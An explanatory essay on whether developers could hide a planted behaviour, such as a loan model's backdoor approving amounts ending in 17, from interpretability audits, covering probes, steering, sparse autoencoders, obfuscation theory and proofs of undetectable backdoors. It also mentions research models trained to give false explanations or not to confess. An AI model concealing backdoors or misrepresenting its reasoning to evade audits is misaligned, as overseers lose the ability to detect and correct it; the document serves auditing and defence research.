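# Could AI developers deliberately hide a model's behaviour from interpretability audits?

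## Interpretability audits and the ways a behaviour could escape them

An interpretability audit examines the numbers inside an AI model, as well as its answers, to judge what the model might do. A company might commission one before buying a model, or a regulator might ask for one before the model is used in a bank or hospital. The audit is meant to catch what ordinary testing misses, such as behaviour that appears rarely or under conditions nobody thought to test. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) uses the related term "alignment audit" for a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing a hidden objective.

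Any interpretability audit assumes that a behaviour leaves a trace inside the model that the auditor's tools can detect. Could a developer who wants to hide a behaviour build the model so that this trace is missing or unreadable?

The example used throughout is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model to assess loan applications. The firm delivers a model that does well on the bank's own test cases, but it has also trained the model to approve any application that carries a certain mark, whatever the applicant earns. It sells knowledge of the mark to people who want a loan. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which the mark can sit in the last bits of the requested amount. Suppose the mark is an amount ending in 17, and the model is a language model that reads the application as text and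 answers "approve" or "decline". Most people ask for round sums, so hardly any of the bank's test cases carry the mark and the model's accuracy looks fine.

A planted behaviour is one that a developer deliberately puts into a model and does not disclose. If it appears only on certain inputs, it is a backdoor, and the part of the input that sets it off (here, the ending 17) is the trigger.

### Weights and activations

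A language model is a very long calculation. It splits the application into short pieces of text called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds using numbers called weights, which were fixed during training and are the same for every applicant. The intermediate values are called activations, and they differ with every application. At the end, the model has a score for each possible next token, and the bank sees whether "approve" or "decline" scored higher.

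Most current language models are transformers, a design whose layers all add to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next in a form that comes down to

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the list of activations after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what the layer's attention part adds (it carries information from one token's position to another), and m_ℓ is what a second block adds, working on each position by itself. Because the contributions add up, an auditor can take one out, or swap it for another, and watch what happens to the answer.

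Someone who can only submit applications and read the decisions has black-box access. White-box access means also being able to read the model's weights and activations, though how much of either an auditor can see depends on law and contract. *Weight Oracles* (2026) also distinguishes between reading the activations of a particular run and reading the weights without running the model. This distinction matters a good deal for a backdoor, because the rule about 17 has to be in the weights all the time but may show up in the activations only when a marked application comes in.

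A model's own account of its behaviour may be worthless to an auditor. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule over ten named fields, like those on a loan form. They made three versions: one that explains its rule truthfully, one that has learned no explanation, and one that confidently cites irrelevant fields. The third version would, for example, attribute a loan approval to the applicant's steady job when the job had not affected the decision. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, went further and trained their models specifically not to confess.

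Auditors can have all of a model's weights and still be far from understanding them. No weight is labelled "approve if the amount ends in 17", and a single unit of the network often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Auditors therefore use interpretability tools to work out what the weights do.

### Four tools on one loan model

A **probe** is a small classifier that an auditor trains to read some property off the activations. Say the auditor of the loan model has come to suspect the last digits of the amount. She collects applications that end in 17 and applications that do not, runs them all through the model, records the activations h at some layer, and fits

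ŷ = g(W·h + b)

so that ŷ predicts which pile an application came from. W and b are the only things she trains; the loan model stays as it is. She should also fit the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels, because a flexible enough classifier can learn noise, and only the gap between the two accuracies counts in the probe's favour.

If the probe works, the model's activations contain the information that the amount ends in 17, but an honest model that reads the amount probably has its last digits somewhere in its activations too. Barez and colleagues stress that, in general, a successful probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it, and that a failed probe does not show that the information is absent.

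To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor can turn to **steering**, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. One simple recipe takes the average activations on marked applications, subtracts the average on unmarked ones, and calls the difference v. She then feeds in an unmarked application from someone with no income and replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

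where α sets the strength. If "decline" flips to "approve", something along that direction influences the decision. The reverse test removes the component of h that lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether marked applicants lose their advantage. Neither test is clean. A steering vector may push on several things at once, and if removal changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues sketch this same sequence for a model that hides a gender bias: probe for gender, build a steering vector from the probe, see whether decisions move.

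Used this way, both tools require the auditor to already have a specific suspicion, in this case about the last digits. An auditor can also fit a probe to a more general property, such as dishonesty, using examples unrelated to loans, and then run it on loan applications. But that assumes the loan model internally represents its favouritism as dishonesty, when it may only have learned to respond to certain digits.

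A **sparse autoencoder** lets the auditor look without knowing what to look for. It is a second, smaller network which she trains on a large stock of the model's activations. Its first half turns h into a much longer list z, its second half rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which forces most of them to zero and leaves only a handful active for any one input. These active entries are called features, and ideally each stands for one thing a person can name. According to Anthropic, auditors interpret a feature by looking at the contexts in which it is active. They can then switch it on and off to see whether it causes a behaviour.

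With the loan model, the auditor might take a puzzling approval and list the features that were active when the model made the decision. Among "income", "employment" and "city", she might find one that is active on amounts ending in 17. She would need luck to find it, because her samples have to include a marked application, the autoencoder has to have learned a separate feature for the mark, and she has to recognise that feature. A feature with a harmless-looking description can still be part of the mechanism.

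**Circuit analysis** tries to establish how the behaviour comes about. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour, described as components and the connections between them. The basic move is patching. The auditor prepares two applications that are identical except that one asks for 20,017 and the other for 20,000. She runs the marked one, but replaces the activations of some set of components S with the values they had on the unmarked one, and computes

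s = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M is the score for "approve" minus the score for "decline". A large s means that S helps carry the effect of the mark. By repeating this over many components she can trace a path from the digits to the decision. She then tests the path from both ends: does the favour disappear when she disables the path, and does it survive when she disturbs everything else?

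Patching requires a marked application, so the method works best when the auditor has already partly worked out the hidden behaviour. A search that finds nothing also proves little. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical analysis that covers 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception; the circuit may lie in the other 70 per cent. They want auditors to write that they found none among the components they examined, rather than that none exists.

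### Existence, trigger and effect

A developer might want to conceal that a planted behaviour exists, what triggers it, or what it does. An audit can uncover one of these and miss another.

Suppose the auditor browses the loan model's features and finds one that is inactive on every application she has, but makes the model approve any applicant when she switches it on by hand. A legitimate credit model has no obvious use for such a feature. She has strong evidence that someone planted a behaviour and a good idea of what it does, but she doesn't know what triggers it. The bank can send the model back on that evidence, but without knowing the trigger it can't work out which past borrowers bought their loans.

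The auditor might also find the feature for amounts ending in 17, patch it, and see no change in the decision, because in this version of the model that ending leads to a lower interest rate and her metric M measures only approval. She has found the trigger but may well dismiss it, since language models pick up many useless habits from their training text.

People can also see a behaviour's effect without recognising its cause. The bank notices that a few people with no income got loans and defaulted, but it assumes these were ordinary mistakes, since every credit model makes some.

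*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* makes a related distinction for models that someone has intentionally made to serve a particular person or organisation without disclosing it. It separates when the model acts from what it does. The model may act only on a narrow trigger, such as a password, or it may look for opportunities in every conversation. What it does can range from a single fixed action to whatever it judges useful, and in that last case an auditor has no fixed effect to find. If the loan model served a property developer, an auditor might discover that his name affects the model's behaviour but never finish listing what it does for him.

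Partial answers also deserve partial credit. Zhong and colleagues score their auditors both on naming the fields that the hidden rule depends on and on predicting the model's decisions, because knowing that the loan amount matters takes much less information than knowing how it matters. Someone who knew that the amount mattered could try all hundred two-digit endings in an afternoon, while someone who did not would have to consider every property an application can have.

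### Who does the hiding

The firm in the example planted its rule deliberately and controls all of the training. Hidden behaviour can also arise in other ways, and evidence from those cases applies only partly to a developer who hides a behaviour deliberately.

An outsider might slip doctored examples into data that the developer collects, or break in and alter the weights. In that case the developer is on the auditor's side. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* assumes a company that tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way, stops anyone from swapping the deployed model for another, and audits the result itself. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that such an attacker has to get in through an interface the defender controls, and tends to leave traces there in logs, data and code history.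 When the developer is the attacker, the party that keeps the logs is the party with something to hide. (A rogue employee falls in between, depending on how much of the record he can touch. If he is the chief executive, perhaps all of it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts company executives among those a model might secretly serve.)

Training can also hide a behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose one branch of the bank used to add a fee that happened to make its loan requests end in 17, and its staff approved loans freely. A model trained on the bank's past decisions could learn to favour amounts ending in 17. It might also spread that rule over many units that do other work, because networks tend to store things that way. This model could be hard to distinguish from the deliberately rigged one by its internals. An audit may find the rule, but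 auditors would need to check the training records to find out whether anyone intended it.

A model might also conceal aims of its own. Barez and colleagues think that sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. Such a model could use only what training had given it, whereas a developer can study the audit tools beforehand and, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes, keep revising the model until it passes. Penalties can deter a developer, which has money and a reputation to lose, but not a training process.

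If an outsider can get a behaviour past an audit, so can the developer, who can do whatever the outsider did. Showing that auditors catch accidental quirks gives much less reassurance that they would catch a behaviour the developer hid deliberately.

The developer's extra powers come down to four choices:

- **Data.** An outsider may contribute some poisoned examples, but the developer settles the entire training set, and usually also decides which part of it the auditor sees.
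- **Architecture.** The developer decides what kind of network to build. Most audit tools grew up on transformers, and some lose precision even on common variants of the design.
- **Random numbers.** Training normally starts from random weights. Someone who checks the data and the code but takes the random numbers on trust has left the developer a choice, and Goldwasser and colleagues study a provider who follows a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data and tampers with nothing else.
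- **Reference models.** A good way to find what training put into a model is to compare it with a version from before that training. The auditor normally gets that version from the developer. If it already favours 17, the comparison shows no difference.

### What would count as resistance

A planted behaviour resists an audit if the auditor judges the model "clean" even when they know that a behaviour could be concealed.

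A behaviour escapes an audit only if it still works. If hiding the firm's rule stops marked applicants from getting their loans, the model no longer has the behaviour. The audit must also be one that an honest model would pass. An auditor who declares every model suspect will never miss a hidden behaviour, but her audits are no use to a bank.

The last clause matters most. Getting past a fixed checklist is a modest achievement, since the auditor can come back with a new probe trained on fresh examples. Under this standard, she may know the general methods of concealment and choose her tools accordingly. She doesn't know whether this particular model has a secret or, if it does, what the developer's secret is (the number 17 in the example). Cryptographers have a stricter version, under which no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. Any weaker form of resistance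 depends on the auditor's tools, access and budget, so a model may resist one audit but not the next.

Calling a model "clean" means that it has no planted behaviour. By this standard, a firm has failed if the auditor proves that something is planted, even if the trigger stays secret and the firm's customers are never identified.

An audit can also miss a behaviour that nobody tried to hide. If the firm trained in the rule about 17 without trying to hide it and the auditor still misses it, her tools are at fault, and the failure is not evidence about whether concealment works. Testing that requires running the same audit on two models with the same planted behaviour, where the developer tried to hide it in only one, and comparing the results. Missing the rule leaves the bank equally exposed in both cases, but better tools would be certain to help only if nobody had tried to hide it.

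## Proofs about hiding what a program does

The firm in the loan example would like a tool that can rewrite any model without changing its decisions, so that an auditor who reads the weights learns only what any applicant could learn by submitting applications. Cryptographers call this kind of rewriting obfuscation, and they have been proving theorems about it since 2001. The theorems are about programs in general, but they are relevant to AI models because a trained network is also a program, a long and fixed sequence of arithmetic.

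### The virtual black box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) describe an ideal obfuscator O in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 conference paper. O would take a program P and return a program O(P) that computes the same function. O(P) could be larger and slower than P, but only polynomially, not exponentially. For example, doubling the size of P might multiply the size of O(P) by eight. The hardest requirement is the "virtual black box" property, which means that anyone who can efficiently work something out from the code of O(P) could also work it out efficiently by submitting inputs to P and looking at the outputs.

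To make it precise, imagine two people who want to answer the same yes-or-no question about P. The analyst A has the obfuscated code. The querier S has no code and can only send inputs to P. For every efficient A there must be an efficient S such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε

where 1 stands for "yes", S^P means that S may query P, and ε shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as P gets larger. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially.

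In the loan example, A is the auditor, who wants to know whether the model favours applications with some secret mark. If the firm had an obfuscator like this, someone who had never seen the weights could answer that question as reliably as she could.

Barak and colleagues deliberately restricted the definition to yes-or-no questions because they wanted to show that even this weaker version fails. A definition that covered every possible task would fail immediately, since someone with the code can always hand over a working copy of the program, which someone with only query access often can't do.

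### A pair of programs that nobody can obfuscate

Pick two random strings of k bits, α and β. The first program, C, returns β if its input is α, and returns a string of zeros for every other input. The second program, D, takes another program X as its input, runs X on α, and checks whether the result is β:

C(x) = β if x = α, otherwise 00…0

D(X) = 1 if X(α) = β, otherwise 0

Now suppose an obfuscator has scrambled both C and D, and the analyst can't understand a single line of either. She can still run the scrambled D with the scrambled C as its input. Scrambling doesn't change what either program computes, so D still runs its input on α, C still returns β, and D outputs 1 every time.

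The querier is in a much worse position. If k is 128, each query to C has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of hitting α. At a billion queries a second for a century, his chance of seeing anything except zeros is about one in 10²⁰. Querying D is no better, because he would have to write a program that returns β on input α, and he knows neither string. Submitting C itself would work, but he has only C's answers and not its code.

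The final step replaces C with a program Z that returns zeros for every input. The querier sees no difference, since he was already getting zeros. The analyst feeds the scrambled Z to the scrambled D and gets 0 (unless β is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ). So she can tell with near certainty whether she has C or Z, while the querier can only guess. This contradicts the definition, and the argument doesn't depend on how the obfuscator works.

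The code gives her this advantage because it is a short description of what the program does on every input, and she can run other programs on that description. Queries only give the program's outputs on the inputs somebody tried.

The proof still has two gaps. One is that the definition concerns obfuscating a single program, but this argument used two. Barak and colleagues close this gap by combining C and D into one program F, with F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x). The analyst can separate them again by fixing the first input to 0 or 1.

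The other gap is more serious, and it matters for neural networks. A circuit, meaning a fixed arrangement of logic gates, accepts inputs of a fixed length, and the scrambled C may be too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues therefore build a version of D that never has to take in C whole. This D does three things:

- It gives out the bits of α in encrypted form.
- Given any two encrypted bits, it performs one logical operation on them and returns the encrypted result.
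- If someone submits encrypted bits that decrypt to β, it reveals α.

The analyst goes through the scrambled C gate by gate and has D carry out each operation on encrypted bits. This lets her compute C(α) without seeing α. The querier can't do the same because he doesn't have C's gates. This version of the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography makes the same assumption. But an efficient obfuscator of this kind could be used to build one-way functions, and the proof would then apply, so such obfuscators are impossible even without the assumption.

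The result is quite robust. With the same assumption, Barak and colleagues construct programs whose original source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, although queries don't reveal even one particular bit of it. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time doesn't help, and neither does allowing it a small random chance of error on each input. If factoring large numbers is hard, the impossibility also holds for very shallow circuits of threshold gates, which resemble units in a neural network because each switches on when enough of its inputs are on. Barak and colleagues left open whether an obfuscator could succeed if its output only had to match the original on most inputs of some particular kind, which would probably be enough for a firm selling a loan model.

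### What an auditor gains from the theorem

The theorem means that the firm can't buy a tool that is guaranteed to make every model's weights useless to an auditor. This helps the auditor less than it seems to. Every obfuscator fails on at least one program, but she needs a method that works on the particular model she is auditing, and the proof doesn't provide one.

C and Z are a small example of her problem. C has a backdoor with trigger α and effect β, and Z is the same program without the backdoor. The analyst told them apart only because she also had D, a program built to recognise C's backdoor. Nobody releases a loan model with a program that tests for its trigger. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and note that there may be other ways to make programs unintelligible.

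Without D, a secret like α can be very safe. A login server stores a one-way scramble of each password, and a thief who copies the server's files can't feasibly recover a long random password. The thief can still see that there is a password, so scrambling hides the trigger but not its existence. The secret also has to be long, since scrambling can't protect a two-digit ending such as 17.

Code can also be unreadable even when nobody has tried to hide what it does. Barak and colleagues wrote that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and they were thinking of programs written by people, which are easier to read than an ordinary transformer.

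### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Since the strongest notion was impossible, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker one, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator meets this definition if, for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size that give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁). *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, 2020) includes in its formal definition the usual condition that the obfuscated circuit must compute the same function as the original.

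This notion is achievable in principle. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a construction from Barak and colleagues that lists all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the same function. C₀ and C₁ both become the same circuit, so the output doesn't reveal which one it came from. However, the search would take impractically long on any circuit of interest.

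The definition is useful even though it doesn't mention hiding any particular thing. Suppose a brilliant programmer could write a version C′ of the loan model in which the rule about 17 was impossible to find. If we pad the original model C with idle gates until it is as large as C′, the two are the same size and compute the same function, so nobody can tell iO(C) from iO(C′). Anyone holding C′ could produce iO(C′) themselves, so iO(C′) can't reveal anything that C′ doesn't. Therefore iO(C) hides the rule at least as well as C′ does. Cryptographers call this "best-possible" obfuscation, because every equivalent program as large as the padded C also leaks whatever iO(C) leaks. How much that is depends on the function, and the contrived programs in the impossibility proof leak everything.

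None of this yet hides a backdoor. An auditor wants to know whether the firm delivered an honest model H or a rigged model R, and those two compute different functions. When an applicant with no income asks for 20,017, H declines him and R approves him. The definition of iO covers only pairs that agree on every input, so it guarantees nothing about H and R. It does guarantee that she can't tell how the firm wrote the rule into R, but she needs to know whether the rule is there. To cover H and R, cryptographers must also show that nobody can feasibly find an input on which the two differ. They have used arguments of this sort to prove that some backdoors admit no defence.

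An obfuscated model would also be recognisable as one. The bank would receive a vast encrypted circuit instead of the transformer it had ordered, and the auditor would have no activations she could usefully probe. She couldn't conclude that the firm had cheated, since an honest firm might obfuscate its model to protect a trade secret. But the bank could refuse to accept obfuscated models, and an honest firm that wanted the contract could comply.

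### What it costs

This worry is hypothetical for now, because nobody can run iO on anything the size of a language model. *Obfuscation* (2026), the first of three posts on the blog of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, puts the running time of the schemes with the best security proofs above λ¹⁰. Here λ measures how hard the scheme is to break, and cryptographers usually set it at 100 or 120, which makes λ¹⁰ at least 10²⁰. The second post, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), describes the actual running time as longer than the lifetime of the universe.

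Jain and Jin report in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* that, in every general-purpose construction they know of, the security proof loses strength exponentially with the length of the input. A loan application of a few hundred words is thousands of bits long, so the loss would be large.

Faster schemes exist, but the case for their security is weaker. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced one of the slowest steps, a form of encryption that earlier schemes had to repeat for every input bit, with plain matrix multiplication. They estimate that this step runs at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. Their summary still describes iO as "far from practical", because another step, which they did not remove, takes up most of the total running time. *Obfuscation (Part II)* calls the new scheme "planetary", compared with the galactic schemes before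 it.

The security of Diamond iO depends partly on an assumption that its designers introduced. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) observe that every current iO candidate built on lattices, the mathematics most likely to withstand quantum computers, relies on new and non-standard assumptions, and that researchers have already broken many of them.

The code lags behind the paper. Suegami (2025), in *Diamond iO*, a set of workshop slides, listed what the implementation lacked in mid-2025. It encrypted a fixed key and not the whole circuit, it supported only linear operations in one crucial place, and its security settings were possibly too optimistic. Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a summary of a podcast interview with the team. A function of four bits has sixteen possible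 inputs, so a table of all its answers would fit on a sticky note. (Such a table is itself perfect iO, since equivalent programs have identical tables. It just doubles in length with every extra bit.)

The team behind Diamond iO works on Machina iO, a project at PSE, a research group of the Ethereum Foundation. Its road map for 2026, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a third-quarter target of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits. That is enough for eight characters of text, or for the loan amount and little else. A preview copy of the road map set a weaker target, which the team could also meet with a concrete estimate of the hardware cost and performance instead of a working demonstration. One copy lists the whole programme as 10 per cent complete and the other as 20 per cent. By late August the PSE blog had two posts on the subject, but neither announced a 64-bit result,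 and there seems to be no public report that the team met the target.

Could the cost ever come down far enough? Theory sets a surprisingly low floor. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, a paper presented at the Eurocrypt conference in May, proved that an efficient obfuscator can't be free. If it takes in a circuit of s gates, its output must in general have at least on the order of

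s / log s

additional gates. The proof assumes that NP ⊈ BPP, which roughly means that some puzzles with easily checked solutions are hard to solve even for algorithms that may flip coins. Lu and colleagues note that they can't do without this assumption, because if it were false an obfuscator with no overhead would exist.

For a circuit of a trillion gates, log s is about 40, so the floor is around 25 billion extra gates, or 2.5 per cent (ignoring an unspecified constant factor in the theorem). Today's schemes are many orders of magnitude above that, and no known theorem prevents someone from closing most of the gap. *Obfuscation* sketches an optimistic future in which people and AI systems remove one bottleneck after another until a run of a small program takes a day on a powerful graphics processor. A regulator can reasonably ignore iO in 2026, but a rule that depends on iO staying this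 slow would be unwise.

### White-box cryptography

Engineers have tried to hide keys in programs without waiting for proofs that it can be done. A film-streaming app, for example, has to decrypt films on a device the customer fully controls, so it needs a key the customer can't extract. White-box cryptography is the attempt to write such a program. The attacker has all the code, can run it as often as he likes, and can inspect and change every intermediate value, much as an auditor with white-box access can with a model.

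Attempts to hide a key inside a program have a poor record. In a public contest held in 2017 alongside CHES, a conference on cryptographic engineering, designers submitted 94 programs for the standard cipher AES, each with a hidden key. Attackers recovered every key, and the longest any program lasted was 28 days. After the next contest, in 2019, researchers published an attack that broke its three winning entries.

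These contests show how fragile homemade disguises are when skilled people attack them, but the attackers had advantages that a model auditor lacks. They knew that every program contained a key, they knew which cipher it used, and they could quickly check a guess by encrypting something with it. The loan auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so if she finds nothing after 28 days, the model may have no hidden rule or the rule may be well hidden. On the other hand, the contest designers failed even though they only had to protect 128 bits inside a small, well-understood algorithm.

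A newer approach called local mixing is an attempt to revive this tradition. It rewrites a circuit through a long series of small changes that preserve its function, but its designers have no proof that reduces its security to an established mathematical problem. They hope people will come to trust it as they came to trust the hash functions that secure much of the internet, through attack and repair, and that AI can shorten this process from decades to a few years. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) calls this "a wild and risky bet" on top of "a graveyard of failed attempts". If it works, it could provide usable obfuscation well before the schemes with better proofs do, but an auditor would have to rely on the fact that nobody had broken it yet.

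### Rice's theorem and networks of fixed size

People sometimes cite an older result, Rice's theorem, as proof that auditing must fail even when nobody has scrambled the program. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To prove this, suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it ever approves an applicant with no income. For any program Q, we can write a new program that first runs Q and then, if Q finishes, approves everybody. The new program approves an applicant with no income exactly when Q finishes, so the checker would reveal whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs, so no such checker can exist. With small adjustments, the same argument works for any other non-trivial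 property of a program's behaviour.

It doesn't work on the loan model. The trick needs a program that may run for any length of time, whereas the model performs a fixed number of operations for each token and accepts only a limited number of tokens. Barak and colleagues draw the same line between general programs, which accept infinitely many inputs, and circuits, which accept finitely many. With finitely many inputs there is an algorithm that always gives the right answer, which is to try them all. (Connect the model to unlimited external memory and let it run indefinitely, and Rice's theorem can apply again.)

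In practice, the auditor could not try every possible input. If the application form has ten fields with a thousand possible entries each, there are 10³⁰ possible applications, and testing a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. If the model reads free text, there are roughly 10⁹⁴⁰ possible inputs of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

An auditor might find a better method than brute force, but the problem is a finite relative of the one in Rice's theorem. Deciding whether any input makes a circuit output "approve" is the satisfiability problem. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly for every circuit, and most experts think none exists. Barak and colleagues call it "highly speculative" to suppose that the only useful thing to do with a circuit is to run it. They showed that one formal conjecture along these lines, a version of Rice's theorem for programs with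 limited resources, is false. Even if the problem is hard in the worst case, it may be easy for a particular model.

The auditor can still test a small part of the problem exhaustively. She can take one applicant with no income, hold everything else on the form fixed, and try every whole amount up to 100,000. This would take an afternoon of computing, and with the firm's rule in place she would find a thousand approvals, all for amounts ending in 17. If the rule had depended on the amount and the spelling of the street name together, the same search would probably have found nothing.

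## Proofs about undetectable backdoors and about defences against them

Obfuscation can hide how the firm wrote its rule into the loan model, but the firm needs to hide that the rule exists. To do that, it has to deliver a model that an auditor can't tell from one without the rule. Cryptographers have proved that this is possible for some kinds of model. There are also proofs that the bank can sometimes protect itself anyway, by screening applications as they arrive or by correcting the model's answers without learning whether anyone tampered with it.

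### The definition

Goldwasser and colleagues start from an honest training procedure, Train, which the client can specify. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h that answers 1 or −1, here "approve" or "decline". A cheating firm has two procedures of its own:

- Backdoor takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key.
- Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns a slightly altered input x′ on which the decision flips, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

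The backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test T satisfies

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| ≤ ε

where 1 means "rigged" and ε shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the models grow. In other words, any test that finishes in reasonable time raises the alarm on rigged models almost exactly as often as on honest ones. The definition has one version for tests with query access only and another for tests with white-box access.

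A model that meets this definition must be about as accurate as an honest one, because a test can measure accuracy. The rule about 17 doesn't come close to meeting it, since an auditor can try all hundred endings. Under the definition, the alteration can differ for every application, and it depends on a key far too long to guess. A customer would bring the firm his form, and the firm would tell him which small details to change.

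### The theorems of 2022 and 2026

An auditor who can only query a model can't rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, assuming only that secure digital signatures exist, that a developer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", which means that someone who has seen many inputs altered to trigger it, even inputs they chose themselves, still can't alter a new one.

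That theorem no longer protects the firm once the auditor can read the weights. For this white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues proved two narrower results about models built on random features, which pass their input through a layer of random numbers and train a simple classifier on the result. In both cases, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even if the auditor sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network of people.

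Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, went on to networks with many layers and proved a stronger kind of secrecy. Their backdoors are statistically undetectable, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power does little better than chance. The network has to meet three conditions:

- Its first layer consists of random numbers from a normal distribution, which training never changes, and it compresses an input of n numbers into a shorter list of m.
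- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

Two inputs "collide" if the network gives them almost the same output. The key to this backdoor turns any input into a different one that collides with it, rather than one that flips the network's decision. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find a single pair that collides anywhere near as closely.

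Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first three results in this table, and Bogdanov and colleagues proved the last.

| Kind of model | What the auditor can see | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to her queries | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features | Weights, training data, random numbers | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs | Weights, training data, random numbers | Planted cliques are hard to find on average |
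| Deep network with a fixed random first layer | All weights | Nothing, for undetectability; hard lattice problems, for the claim that outsiders can't find collisions |

### Guessing at even odds

Bogdanov and colleagues measure secrecy by total variation distance. Write ρ₀(w) for the probability density of a set of weights w under honest training, and ρ₁(w) for its density under the rigged version. The distance is

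d = ½ ∫ |ρ₁(w) − ρ₀(w)| dw

It is 0 if both procedures produce the same models equally often, and 1 if no model could come from both.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hands the auditor an honest model on heads and a rigged one on tails. However elaborate her test is, it comes down to a set R of models that she will call rigged. If P₀(R) and P₁(R) are the chances that an honest and a rigged model fall into that set, she is right with probability

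½ P₁(R) + ½ (1 − P₀(R)) = ½ + ½ (P₁(R) − P₀(R)) ≤ ½ + ½ d

because the two probabilities can't differ by more than d for any set. At d = 0.01 she is right at most 50.5 per cent of the time. Over a thousand models, she could expect at most 505 correct verdicts, against 500 for someone who ignores the models and tosses a coin. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis can't beat this figure, since everything they measure follows from the weights.

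Seeing more models would help. For a batch of k independently trained models, all honest or all rigged, the distance is at most k times as large. If the distance is 0.01 for one model, a regulator would need at least 98 models to be right 99 per cent of the time.

The distance d is smaller when the first layer compresses its input more strongly. Bogdanov and colleagues show that, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, d is at most about √(m/n) for a layer that reduces n numbers to m. For this bound to reach 0.01, n has to be about 10,000 times m, as when a layer reduces a million numbers to a hundred. They also found a quick test that comes close to the bound, in which the auditor adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights and checks whether the total is slightly low. The auditor therefore has a real chance of detecting the backdoor when the compression is milder. Their own demonstration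 network, which processes small pictures of clothing, reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57. They left the exact distance at such sizes for later work.

### How far these theorems reach

None of the white-box theorems covers the bank's loan model. The model is a transformer, so it begins by looking up each token in a table of trained vectors and has no frozen random layer. It also ends by choosing between two words, which the 2026 theorem does not allow because it requires that the later layers not compress their input. For the same reason, Bogdanov and colleagues built their demonstration network to output a long list of numbers describing each picture rather than a classification. They mention an extension of the 2022 work to some language models, which relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. Even the honest models in that extension contain obfuscated circuits, which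 the bank could refuse to accept.

The key also gives its holder only narrow powers. In the 2022 theorems, the holder can change the classification of one input at a time. In the 2026 theorem, the holder can only produce a different application that gets nearly the same output, so the key can't turn a declined application into an approved one. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question. Nobody has proved in this way that a developer can hide an aim that a model pursues across many conversations, or a skill such as breaking into computers. If an aim influenced one conversation in a hundred, a random sample of 500 would have a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one affected conversation, although the auditor would still have to recognise the aim.

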